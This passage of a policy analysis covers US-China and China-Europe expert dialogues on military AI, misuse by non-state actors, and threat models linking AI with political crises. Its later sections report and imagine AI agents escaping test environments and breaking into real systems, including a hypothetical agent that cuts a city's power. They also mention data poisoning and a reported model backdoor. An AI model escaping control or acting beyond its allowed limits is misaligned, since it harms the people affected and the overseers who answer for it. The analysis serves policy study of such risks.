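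Sisson's closing comment on her crisis model comes closest to a reply from the delegates. She wrote that discussion of military AI tends to be either too technical for decision-makers to follow or too abstract to yield any principle, and that both problems hinder action. She deliberately kept her model simple to help well-meaning people in both countries prepare for a time when politics allows them to do more.

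This is a fair defence of having policy people decide which problems matter, but it is weaker when the discussion turns to remedies. Whether an operator can really overrule a targeting system depends on how the system displays its uncertainty and how many seconds it gives the operator to respond, and a former diplomat is not the best judge of either. Sun asked in his reply for more precise technical categories, and Sisson accepted that her model was not that detailed.

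### Terrorists, criminals and AI

Early in 2026 the delegates published four essays, two from each side, that together analyze the threat of AI misuse by non-state actors. Chan wrote the first, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, building on remarks Kahl had made at a recent round of the dialogue.

The non-state actors Kyle Chan considers are individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations. He is concerned about "malicious uplift", the extra harm that AI enables people to do. He describes the use of AI in cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing, chemical and biological weapons, target selection, attack rehearsal and small autonomous drones. Biological weapons worry him most. AI might help someone design, make and spread a pathogen, and spreading it would otherwise be a major obstacle.

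Chan writes that AI can help unsophisticated groups develop such weapons "at an expert level". The laboratory trial with 153 novices does not support a claim this strong.

The Chinese delegates' own report is more careful on this point. Xiao calls chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse improbable but extremely serious, and notes that proof of actual misuse is still at an early stage. Her best evidence is a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The study tested what the models could explain, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work. Sun describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental. His examples are mostly propaganda, such as a video with an AI-generated newsreader that supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch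 circulated after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024.

Qi Haotian of Peking University considers when a capability becomes dangerous, which Chan's list does not address. He argues that the worst risks arise when AI capabilities combine with other factors. An AI tool for designing organisms is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. A deepfake does limited harm on its own but far more as part of a coordinated campaign in a fragile political setting. A government can therefore reduce the danger without changing the AI model, for instance by inspecting laboratories.

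Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, so that criminals cannot switch to whichever country's models are less restricted. They would also share information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up a hotline for attacks whose origin is disguised. For example, if a criminal group attacked an American power company and made the attack appear to come from China, officials could use the hotline to compare evidence before either government retaliated.

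Qi sets three conditions for such cooperation. It should deal with specific dangerous uses and leave out political values, proceed in small steps, and not hold back poorer countries' development. He suggests starting with parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, limited exchanges between regulators, and joint discussion of scenarios in Track 2 meetings.

Sharing information about suspects would be the hardest part, because the parties would first have to agree on who counts as a suspect. In the Chinese report, Li uses the broadest meaning of "non-state actor", which includes companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorists. He also lists attempts to split the country among the threats to national security. The US government would not want to hand over data about, for example, a Tibetan exile group. Chan's proposal could work if the exchange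 were limited to technical details, such as the prompts an attacker used, because that would avoid much of the difficulty.

All these texts carry the views of their authors. The table separates the delegations' common positions from proposals that have narrower support.

| Position | Who supports it in writing |
|---|---|
| Humans make the final decision to use nuclear weapons | Both delegations, according to Brookings |
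| AI-enabled weapons comply with international law and stay under appropriate human oversight or control | Both delegations, according to Brookings |
| The two countries should cooperate against misuse by non-state actors | All four essayists on the subject |
| Common safeguards for models, shared information on attackers | Chan proposes them; O'Hanlon and Qi broadly agree |
| A pledge not to use AI against the other's nuclear command | Kahl |
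| Bans on some military uses of AI, and notice of deployments | Sun |
| A settlement between China and Taiwan | O'Hanlon |

### Whether two countries are enough

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, calls cooperation between China and the United States necessary but "far from sufficient". He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments kept from terrorists by controlling rare materials, making each state answer for the companies and people on its territory, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, since models, computing power and data are spread across civilian industry and copies cost almost nothing. Zheng wants the two governments to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations, where they might develop into a system for preventing the spread of the most dangerous uses.

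How much the United States and China can achieve alone depends on the measure. A hotline between them requires no other country. Common rules for new models would also achieve a lot, since American and Chinese companies make most of the best ones, though the rules would come too late for open-weight models already in circulation. Policing requires help from other countries. Lu expects malicious groups to settle in countries that lack the means to trace them, and neither the United States nor China can replace local investigators there. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings recommends in his reply to Chan, also depends on other countries.

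O'Hanlon doubts that even the bilateral part will hold while the two powers are preparing to use advanced technology against each other. He ends by arguing, in what he calls a provocation, that within the lifetimes of most of his readers China and Taiwan should find a form of coexistence both can accept. No other essayist discusses this idea. His argument puts him closer to Xiao than to his colleague Edelman, because he and Xiao both think technical cooperation will go only as far as the political relationship allows.

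## The China-Europe dialogue on AI and international security

CISS runs a parallel series of talks with Europeans in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a foundation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts. The two organisations held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 on how military AI could start or worsen a conflict. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) sets out the results.

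The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) proposed the subject at a meeting with CISS on 24 October 2023, where it argued for a dialogue on the risks and governance of military AI, according to CISS (2023). HD wanted to find out whether academics and former officials could agree on limits in private before military AI systems became too common to restrict. It had already spent two years consulting Chinese, American, European and Latin American experts on a draft code of conduct for military AI. The draft resembles the voluntary code produced by the older series of US-China talks that met in Thailand in 2024. HD may therefore have been the unnamed convener of that series, but its page on the draft does not mention Thailand.

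### Who met, and where

| Meeting | Date and place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early 2024; the organisers' later accounts give no place | Sorting the risks and finding shared concerns |
| Second | 13 May 2024, online | How AI advice to commanders could cause unintended escalation on land and at sea |
| Third | 8 September 2024, Seoul | Causes of such escalation and remedies for it; responsibility for AI weapons |
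| Fourth | 12 February 2025, Munich | AI in current wars; confidence-building measures; AI safety |

CISS (2024) reports that participants in the second meeting came from Tsinghua, Peking, Leiden and Amsterdam universities, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and other institutions. Both sides included people who worked for their country's defence establishment, at the Chinese military's National Defence University and at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, a government body.

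The third meeting took place the day before governments opened a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. CISS (2024) names six Chinese guests, two of them former academics at the National Defence University, but no European participants apart from HD's adviser. According to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more than 30 scholars attended the fourth meeting, and the speakers included Xue Lan and Nehal Bhuta, an international lawyer at the University of Edinburgh. CISS had called the second and third rounds a "China-EU" dialogue but called the fourth "China-Europe", which is more accurate because the series has a Swiss convener and had a speaker from Britain.

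On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Lu Chuanying, Li Qiang and Qi Haotian took part in both this dialogue and the Brookings talks. In 2026 CISS held the two dialogues back to back in Munich, with the Americans arriving the day after the Europeans' meeting. Because the Chinese participants overlap, similar conclusions from the two dialogues are weaker evidence about Chinese expert opinion than they would be if CISS had sent different people.

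Public money pays for most of HD's work. Seven governments, including those of Switzerland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark, provide its core funding, and the EU and Germany are also major donors, according to HD's *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace* (2026). European governments thus have a closer financial link to HD than the US government has to the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, which rely on private foundations. However, HD's annual accounts do not show who paid for its talks with CISS.

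### An organisers' summary

The summary has no signatories or list of participants, and it doesn't identify who drafted it or indicate whether the participants approved the wording. CISS issued it in its own research series with descriptions of both organisations, so it is best read as the organisers' account of the discussions. It is dated April 2026, and CISS posted it on 18 June, 16 months after the last meeting it covers.

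There are small signs that the Chinese side drafted at least part of the text. The English version calls China and Europe "two major forces for global peace and stability". The Chinese version puts "two major forces" in quotation marks, as if quoting a stock phrase, and the phrase is common in Chinese diplomacy.

The two versions also differ on how much the participants agreed. They "identified a common set of risks" in the English version but only discussed the risks in the Chinese one. In both versions, they firmly agreed that the security risks of AI are urgent and that the dialogue should continue. Both also acknowledge that Chinese and European participants had different views and priorities on some issues, but neither identifies the issues, so a reader can't tell whether the disagreements were minor or concerned the main subject of the talks.

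### Four kinds of risk

The summary begins with the technical weaknesses of military AI. A system may have learned from unrepresentative data, and even its makers may not understand its reasoning. An enemy may poison the training data or mount an adversarial attack, which means altering what the system sees to make it misidentify something. For example, a pattern painted on the roof of a lorry might make the system classify the lorry as a missile launcher.

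Human weaknesses can make these faults more dangerous. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. AI also speeds up decisions, which leaves an officer less time to notice the contradiction.

Other risks arise in the field, where a system that worked in trials may fail, people may misinterpret its behaviour, and deepfakes can add to the confusion. At the strategic level, the participants thought AI might lower the threshold for using force and deepen mistrust between states. The summary does not explain why the threshold would fall, but one likely reason is that a government risks fewer of its own soldiers when it sends machines.

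The list is sensible but does not rank the risks or estimate their likelihood. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, which were central to the principles agreed in the Brookings talks, probably because HD discusses nuclear risks between China and Europe in other meetings, held in Beijing, The Hague and Berlin in 2025.

### How a fishing boat could start a crisis

The participants worked through two scenarios. The maritime one concerned decision-support systems, software that combines sensor data, identifies objects and recommends actions but does not fire weapons itself. The participants examined the risk that such a system could mistake a civilian vessel for a military one.

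Suppose a frigate is patrolling a crowded strait at night. Its software was trained mainly on images of warships and large cargo ships, with few of small wooden boats. A fishing boat with its radio beacon switched off turns towards the frigate, and the software labels it a probable attack craft. The captain has two minutes to decide, trusts the label and opens fire. The coastguard and navy of the boat's home country then give different accounts, and its foreign ministry cannot find anyone on the other side who knows what happened.

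The details of this example are invented, but its causes are the ones the participants identified: deficient training data, bias, automated decision-making, and the lack of standard procedures for communication between agencies and countries.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Proposed safeguard | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | The software mislabels an unfamiliar boat | Reduce bias and make the system more reliable | Who would check a navy's secret training data |
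| Decision | The captain trusts the label and has little time | Slow down the decision and leave room for human judgement | How long to wait if the threat may be real |
| Aftermath | Agencies and governments give conflicting accounts | Share information about incidents quickly | Which channel to use, and how much a navy would reveal |

The summary recommends that people retain the final decision, but the captain did make the final decision and the boat's crew still died. Better training data or a second source of information that did not depend on the software might have prevented the deaths.

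At the Seoul meeting, the experts had proposed broader remedies for unintended escalation, including safer technology, better training, improved decision-making at the strategic level and more transparency. These cover more than human approval alone, but they don't specify procedures, so a navy could agree to all of them without changing how its ships operate.

The land scenario dealt with AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone and who is responsible when one causes unintended harm. The participants considered the system itself, its operators and the people who oversee decisions. They also separated technical design standards from operational policy. If a weapon hits an ambulance because its software cannot recognise one, the fault lies in the design, and new software could fix it. New software would not stop a commander from using a weapon in a city despite its maker's warning that it was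 unreliable there, because that fault lies in the policy or the order.

On this subject the summary is weaker than the account CISS published after the Seoul meeting. According to that account, experts from both sides agreed that AI weapons would not change the basic principles of the laws of war. They also wanted stricter standards for identifying targets and mechanisms to keep a human involved in the decision to strike. The summary omits both the laws of war and the stricter standards. The organisers may simply have shortened the text, or someone may have objected. A government official who read only the summary would miss some of the experts' most specific points of agreement.

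### Confidence-building without specific measures

Confidence-building measures were a central subject of the talks. Interest in them has grown because a treaty looks unlikely. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) describes global negotiations on military AI as deadlocked and presents such measures as a way forward. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in a lecture at Tsinghua that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term and called for pragmatic dialogue instead, Carol Yang reported in the South China Morning Post.

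The participants recommended going step by step, giving priority to core technical risks, such as bias and unreliability, and to helping each side understand the other's technical approach. They also recommended that countries exchange more information so that they could respond quickly to serious incidents and newly discovered flaws. The participants wanted to cover a system's whole life, and at the Munich meeting they discussed design, deployment, use and incidents.

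The problem with starting from technical risks is that an army can remove a bias from its own software without telling anyone. That makes the software safer, but it gives other countries no new reason for confidence unless they learn of the change and believe it. Exchanging information does more to build confidence, but the summary does not specify what countries would exchange, with whom or how soon. Colin Kahl's proposals in the Brookings dialogue, such as advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, were much closer to something an army could carry out.

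The summary then describes three obstacles:

- **Transparency.** AI systems are often "black boxes", and countries have different rules on access to data and disclosure of algorithms. The participants wanted more research on explaining AI decisions and smaller gaps between national rules. The second remedy would do little for military AI, since the EU's AI Act, for example, exempts it.
- **Speed.** The participants wanted to slow AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, but accepted that an emergency may leave no time for careful review. They called for a balance between speed and safety.
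- **Private companies.** Firms develop much of the technology, which weakens governments' direct control over it. The participants wanted a clearer division of responsibility between companies and states.

Speed is the hardest obstacle, and the summary does not resolve it. A navy that pauses for a minute before acting on a warning is safer if the warning is false but worse off if it is true. It will be reluctant to pause if it thinks its opponent will not. The two sides could agree on a common delay for peacetime encounters, when a real attack is less likely, but the summary contains no such proposal.

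Both formal recommendations concern the dialogue itself. The organisers want to hold regular high-level meetings of experts and to invite people from defence, foreign policy and governance institutions as observers. In the Chinese version, the observers are "official representatives", to be invited as appropriate. Their presence would move the talks towards Track 1.5 and let officials hear the arguments directly. It could also make the experts more cautious, particularly the Chinese participants, who might have to disagree with their government's position in front of its representatives.

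### What European participation changes

The clearest advantage of talking to Europeans is that Europe is not China's main rival in AI. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) set up the talks because it thought that a lack of engagement between China and Europe was adding to the risk of misunderstanding, according to *HD's impact in 2024* (2025). HD reported that tensions between Europe and the United States added impetus to its wider China-Europe meetings in 2025.

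The texts offer some evidence that this makes technical subjects easier to raise. In the Brookings exchange, Xiao blamed American export controls and talk of an AI race for the lack of trust. The summary of the talks with Europeans that she helped lead mentions neither. But the comparison is rough, because she wrote the first text under her own name and organisers tend to keep grievances out of joint summaries.

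Europe is also not neutral. According to China-US Focus, the United States and Europe increasingly coordinated export controls, including restrictions on advanced chips, and NATO took up military AI. A Chinese participant could reasonably see a European defence researcher as a member of the opposing alliance, though less threatening than an American one.

Europeans have less at stake in the maritime scenario because Chinese ships are more likely to have a dangerous encounter with American or Philippine vessels than with European ones. This makes the scenario easier to discuss calmly, but a communication procedure agreed only between China and Europe would not cover the most likely crises. HD could raise the idea in other forums, because it also runs maritime security talks between Chinese and American experts and has supported meetings of coastguards from China and Southeast Asia.

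European experts also have little influence over the leading American AI developers. This hardly matters for how a European or Chinese navy uses its own software, but it matters more for the topics the dialogue took up next, at its fifth round in Munich on 10 February 2026. According to CISS (2026), more than 20 experts discussed the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, the different roles of open and closed models, and how to monitor and report incidents. The Europeans could discuss safeguards for both kinds of model but could not speak for the leading developers, which are mostly American or Chinese. Europe can, however, regulate its own large market, which gives foreign companies a reason to listen.

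HD makes only modest claims for the talks. Its report on 2025 mentions AI in the China-Europe dialogue once, saying that issues from a Geneva meeting that September fed into the talks. At that meeting, military and foreign ministry officials from 12 states discussed how decision-support systems could cause escalation. The influence HD describes therefore ran from officials to experts, the opposite of what Track 2 organisers usually hope for. HD reports that a study group of Chinese and Indian cyber experts produced recommendations that are now under review at a higher level, but it makes no such claim for the military AI talks with CISS.

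China's official position also makes it hard to tell whether the dialogue had any effect. At a summit on military AI, a Chinese representative called for weapons to remain under human control, as the dialogue's participants did. But Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join the summit's declaration. Chinese experts' support for human control in a private dialogue therefore does not indicate that Beijing will accept a specific international text.

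### Other European and British channels

Several other unofficial talks involve European organisers, but few have published detailed results on AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, held four roundtables between 2022 and 2024 with participants from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes the roundtables' main subject as AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The organisers also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The roundtables have an advantage over the CISS-HD talks because they bring together participants from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

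The Geneva centre also brought Chinese and American experts to Vienna in December 2025 to discuss how their countries could work together on AI and nuclear energy. It published a chair's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). The chair writes such summaries, so the participants don't have to agree on the wording.

German and Chinese experts met in Beijing and Shanghai in December 2024. *Track 2 Dialogue* (2024), a notice from the think tank interface, lists the regulation of new technologies among their subjects but reports no conclusions.

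Older China-Europe talks on cyber security may offer a better model for lasting work. The Sino-European Cyber Dialogue held its ninth meeting in Berlin in 2021 with support from the Chinese and several European governments, according to HCSS, the Dutch think tank that co-hosted it. A separate group of Chinese and European lawyers met for the fifth time in October 2025 to work on how international law applies in cyberspace, EU Cyber Direct reports. Because its subject is narrow, the same specialists can return to it each year. A group like this would suit the question of who is responsible for an AI weapon's mistakes.

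Britain has contributed to the published record mainly by hosting IDAIS meetings at Ditchley and in London. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between Britain and China. Officials from the two countries then held a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025 (CGTN, 2025). They met there again a year later and agreed to deepen cooperation on AI governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026).

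Official talks can be as hard to assess as unofficial ones. After the 2025 meeting, *AI Safety in China #21* could not confirm whether the officials had discussed frontier risk, because the Chinese account gave little detail and the British government had not published its own.

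## Threat modelling where AI meets political risk

The crises in the China-Europe scenarios begin with a machine's mistake. Other dangers arise when AI capabilities combine with political conditions, such as an election, unrest or an international crisis, to cause harm that neither would cause alone. A working term for this is AI-political convergence. For example, a forged recording of a general ordering an attack might only embarrass the army when tensions are low, but it could start a war during a naval standoff.

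No dialogue between China and other countries is known to have published a full threat model of this kind. The closest is one line in the summary of the China-Europe dialogue. According to CISS, the participants thought disinformation and deepfakes could worsen international tensions by intensifying "information and cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape how an opponent's leaders and public think. The organisers listed this among operational risks, alongside systems that malfunction in the field, and neither of the dialogue's two scenarios develops it. At most, the participants agreed that the danger exists. The summary does not cover who would make the forgeries, when they would do the most harm or what might stop them.

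Other meetings touched on the subject. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum held a workshop at Fudan University with two Chinese partners, one of them Tongji University's Center for AI and Politics Studies. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes sessions on regulation and international agreements, including a comparison of Chinese and American rules on authenticating AI-generated content, but no model of political harm. In the Brookings-Tsinghua exchange, Qi Haotian contributed the central idea that a deepfake does more damage in a fragile political setting, but did not set out the steps by which it does so.

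The word "convergence" can also mislead because sources use it for different things. According to AI Safety in China, a Chinese government white paper on arms control uses it for the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. The Strategic Foresight Group's report *The Essential Convergence* is, according to GCSP, about policymakers in different political systems worrying about the same extreme risks.

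### How to build such a model

As in ordinary threat modelling, an analyst sets out the actor, the AI capability, the steps to harm and what could interrupt them. Where AI meets political risk, the analyst also needs to identify the political condition that makes the capability dangerous and the signs that would warn people in time.

Political risk changes threat modelling in two ways. First, elections and border disputes cannot be fixed like a software flaw, so some safeguards have to be ready before a tense period begins. Second, the last step before harm is usually a decision by a person, such as a voter, a rioter or a minister. Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability on a simulated network, but they have no comparable way to find out what a frightened cabinet would do.

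An analyst can check whether a case really involves convergence by considering what would happen without the AI, and then without the political risk. Rumours caused riots long before AI, so an analyst modelling AI-driven unrest has to show what AI adds, perhaps more convincing forgeries or thousands of messages in a minority language that the forger does not speak. If the riot would probably have happened without AI, the case is one of ordinary rumour-driven unrest.

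The table applies the method to four pathways. It is a reconstruction, and no dialogue has endorsed it.

| Pathway | Actor and capability | Political condition | Harm | Warning sign | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of opinion | A state or group writes and targets messages in bulk | A close election or unrest | People vote or riot because of false beliefs | Many new accounts push one claim | Platforms trace coordinated accounts |
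| Forged evidence in a crisis | Someone makes a convincing recording of an order or attack | Two governments already expect a clash | A leader retaliates for something that never happened | Nobody can find the recording's source | Governments can authenticate each other's messages |
| An AI incident blamed on a rival | An agent breaks out of a test, or criminals direct one | Recent accusations of hacking | A government punishes a rival that ordered nothing | A developer loses track of an agent | Developers report escapes, and governments compare evidence |
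| Seizing or entrenching power | Officials use AI to watch opponents or replace staff who might refuse orders | An emergency or a disputed succession | Citizens can no longer remove their rulers | Leaders take over AI systems without outside checks | Courts and legislatures can inspect and stop their use |

The evidence for the four rows varies in strength. For the first two, the evidence from the dialogues is the line in the China-Europe summary and a few examples, such as the AI newsreader video that Islamic State supporters circulated after the Moscow concert hall attack. The video shows that extremists make such material, but it came after the attack and did not cause it. Colin Kahl's proposal for checking that a message on a crisis line is genuine shows that at least one former senior official takes forgery seriously.

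The third row has the best support, because AI agents have already broken into real systems. The fourth has the least support in the dialogues' public texts. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 drew a red line against AI systems that seek power for themselves, and later texts on misuse dealt with non-state actors. Neither covers a government or faction that uses obedient AI to keep itself in power. Delegates close to any government would have an obvious reason to avoid that subject.

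### An escaped agent in a tense week

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills during a confrontation over Taiwan. An error in the set-up leaves the agent connected to the internet. It enters the network of a Chinese electricity company, treats the network as part of the test and cuts off power to a city. Nobody in Washington knows about the attack, but Chinese investigators trace it to computers in the United States.

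The details are invented, but the first steps have happened. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes the July intrusion at Hugging Face to escaped OpenAI agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that exploited faults in a test environment to break out and enter real outside systems. It also warns that agents pursuing a legitimate task could form an intention to attack along the way and, in severe cases, cause large-scale incidents without warning.

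That passage could matter in a crisis. Players in the role play before the Thai meeting concluded that nobody would believe an algorithm was to blame for a strike when relations were tense. Official Chinese guidance now describes an attack that no person ordered, so if an American offered this explanation, Chinese experts would already recognise the scenario, though they might still think it was a lie.

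An investigator who has read warnings about foreign AI will find a hostile explanation for the power cut easy to believe. According to The Straits Times, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned on 13 September 2026 that advanced American systems, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could put the country's critical infrastructure at serious risk. In an English commentary, CISS reports that China's national vulnerability database had identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. American officials were also considering further security reviews of Chinese models. CISS warns that such moves could become a cycle of escalation.

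Rumours spread, and someone posts a forged video of an American officer boasting about the attack. Crowds gather outside a consulate. Chinese leaders have to respond before they know what happened. If they order a cyberattack on an American utility, Washington will think the strike was unprovoked, because it knows of no earlier attack.

The table shows where experts might part ways.

| Step | What many Chinese experts might emphasise | What many Western experts might emphasise | Safeguard both might accept |
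|---|---|---|---|
| The agent escapes | American companies are racing ahead without a national AI law | The model went beyond the limits its developer had set | Developers isolate such tests and log every outside connection |
| The power fails | Washington is responsible for what its companies do | The developer caused an accident and should be liable | Operators can run the grid by hand |
| Investigators look for the source | Foreign inspection would expose Chinese networks | Outsiders need records to check each side's account | The two sides exchange a short list of times, addresses and code fragments |
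| The forged video spreads | The authorities should remove it quickly to keep order | Journalists and researchers should be free to examine it | Both governments can prove which statements are really theirs |
| Leaders choose a response | The United States must admit what happened and stop it | China should wait for the evidence | Officials speak on an agreed line before either side retaliates |

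Some of the positions in the table come from people who heard them argued. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in Track 2 talks recalls Chinese experts asking why the United States should lead the discussion when it lacks a basic federal framework for AI. The Americans cited California's law and existing consumer protection rules. Some Chinese experts also feared that joint evaluations could be used to spy on their companies. The other positions in the table are inferred from each side's general arguments, and experts within each country also disagree with one another.

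The July intrusion also began with escaped agents, but without the political condition it led to public disclosure and forensic work, and governments did not retaliate against each other. Accounts still differ on the role of a Chinese open-weight model. The Straits Times says Hugging Face used it to analyse the intrusion, while a Chinese-language commentary published by CISS cites reports that it helped bring the agent under control. The difference is small and probably unintentional, but similar differences would be dangerous during a standoff.

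Hugging Face chose to disclose what had happened, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has publicly wondered what would have followed if it had kept quiet (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). In the hypothetical case, the earliest warning sign would appear inside the American company, whose logs might show within minutes that the agent had left, but its lawyers might advise it to say nothing.

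This limits what a hotline can do. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. An official who answers a call from Beijing can explain the power cut only if the company has already told someone in Washington. Requiring developers to report escapes to their own government is therefore at least as important as the line itself.

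The next escaped agent could also come from a Chinese company. In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Either government might need to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack, so both have a reason to work on this pathway.

### Why biological and cyber risks are easier to share

GCSP describes cyber escalation and help with biological or chemical weapons as the first two extreme risks that policymakers share. Both sides can identify these harms without discussing how either country is governed. An epidemic would kill people in both countries, and engineers can measure how long a cyberattack left a hospital without power.

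Identifying political harm requires a judgement about what healthy politics looks like. Suppose workers use an AI model to translate leaflets and organise a strike across several provinces. A Western expert might call this political participation, while a Chinese official might call it a threat to social stability. If the government uses AI to find and delete the leaflets, the official would list this in a threat model as a safeguard, while the Western expert might list it as an attack.

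Other dialogues have usually dealt with this problem by discussing only non-state actors. That works less well here because governments also try to shape opinion at home and abroad, and only a government can use state powers to entrench itself.

The two sides' vocabulary reflects their different ideas of harm. Paul Triolo writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control. The Track 2 participant writing for Geopolitechs saw the effect in meetings, where Chinese policymakers and industry people concentrated on matters such as chip restrictions, model registration and content rules, while the Americans talked mainly about catastrophic risks and future agents.

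#### The case for treating stability as safety

A serious argument for the Chinese approach is that AI can spread a false report faster than anyone can check it, and the resulting disorder can injure people. If someone forges a broadcast saying that a dam has failed, people may die in the rush to leave before a newspaper can correct the report. A government that can remove the broadcast in minutes has a safeguard that a government relying on open debate lacks.

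Content rules have also given China a working system for overseeing AI. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, writes that the country's 2023 rules on generative AI laid the groundwork for transparency requirements before and after a model's release. Regulators who already know which models exist can ask their developers new questions about hacking or biology. Many Chinese experts told the Geopolitechs writer that their country had built a fairly comprehensive system across several agencies while the United States had not.

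The 2025 version of TC260's framework lists non-interference in other countries' political and social systems as one of the foundations of trustworthy AI. Someone who holds this view can reasonably object on principle to a joint threat model that lets foreigners decide whether China's political order is itself a danger.

#### The case for treating control as a danger

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Beijing has viewed model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. They cite a Chinese standard that tells developers to sample 4,000 items from any set of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers. A benchmark from CAICT, a state think tank, tests how models handle "sensitive politics",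 including territorial sovereignty and historical issues.

These rules also affect foreign users. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. Wong and Fedasiuk write that the political slant survives in downloaded copies even after researchers remove the basic filters, because it comes from the training data. Someone in Brazil who runs such a copy may therefore get the Chinese state's account of Taiwan without knowing that anyone selected it.

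China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risk but calls key parts of the Chinese state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This objection matters in threat modelling because warning signs depend on people being able to report bad news. In the power-cut example, a censor who deletes the forged video might also delete an engineer's post pointing out that the intruder behaved like a runaway program. That post could have prevented the retaliation. A system built to find and suppress false rumours can also be used against opponents, which is the fourth pathway in the table.

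Wong and Fedasiuk are mainly concerned with American competitiveness, and a model's silence about Tiananmen is not evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. But their account of the training rules is strong evidence that the Chinese meaning of safety includes protecting the party's version of events. The stability argument is convincing for a forged dam warning, which is false whoever is in power, but it fails for rumours about the authorities themselves, because they would be judging their own case. Democratic governments also restrict some content, so it would be useful to ask both sides who can challenge a removal and how quickly.

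### From what systems say to what they do

The two meanings have begun to converge. Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI's 2026 review of Chinese AI safety found that, as agents spread, concern was shifting from what systems can say to what they can do. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

Official documents raise similar concerns. TC260's 2024 framework raised the possibility that a future AI would compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version described this happening after a sudden leap in intelligence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the 2025 text kept the party's focus on content but showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines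 on agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision.

Framework 3.0 followed in September. In its preface, TC260 describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks", and agents come first in its list of application risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change on state television in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that what agents do online could now have effects in the physical world. The framework is not binding, but he expected regulators to use it to assess companies.

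Framework 3.0 retains the older concern, warning that bad training data or an attack on a model's safeguards could make it produce illegal information. Two visitors to the same Shanghai conference in July 2026 came away with different impressions. Alvin Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information, and he found that companies gave little priority to the risk of losing control of AI. Triolo thought the meaning of *anquan* was beginning to change and pointed to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem. Both may be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and companies, and Triolo was mainly describing research institutes.

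Xi's speech at the conference is similarly ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it contains his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that the speech does not clearly show concern about AI pursuing the wrong goals. Companies' practices have changed less than the documents have. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI figures showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year.

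China is therefore now concerned about how AI systems behave as well as the content they produce. This makes the risk of an AI agent escaping human control much easier to discuss than it would have been in 2023. It does little to help discussion of opinion manipulation, because the two sides still disagree about what the harm is.

### Leaving legitimacy out

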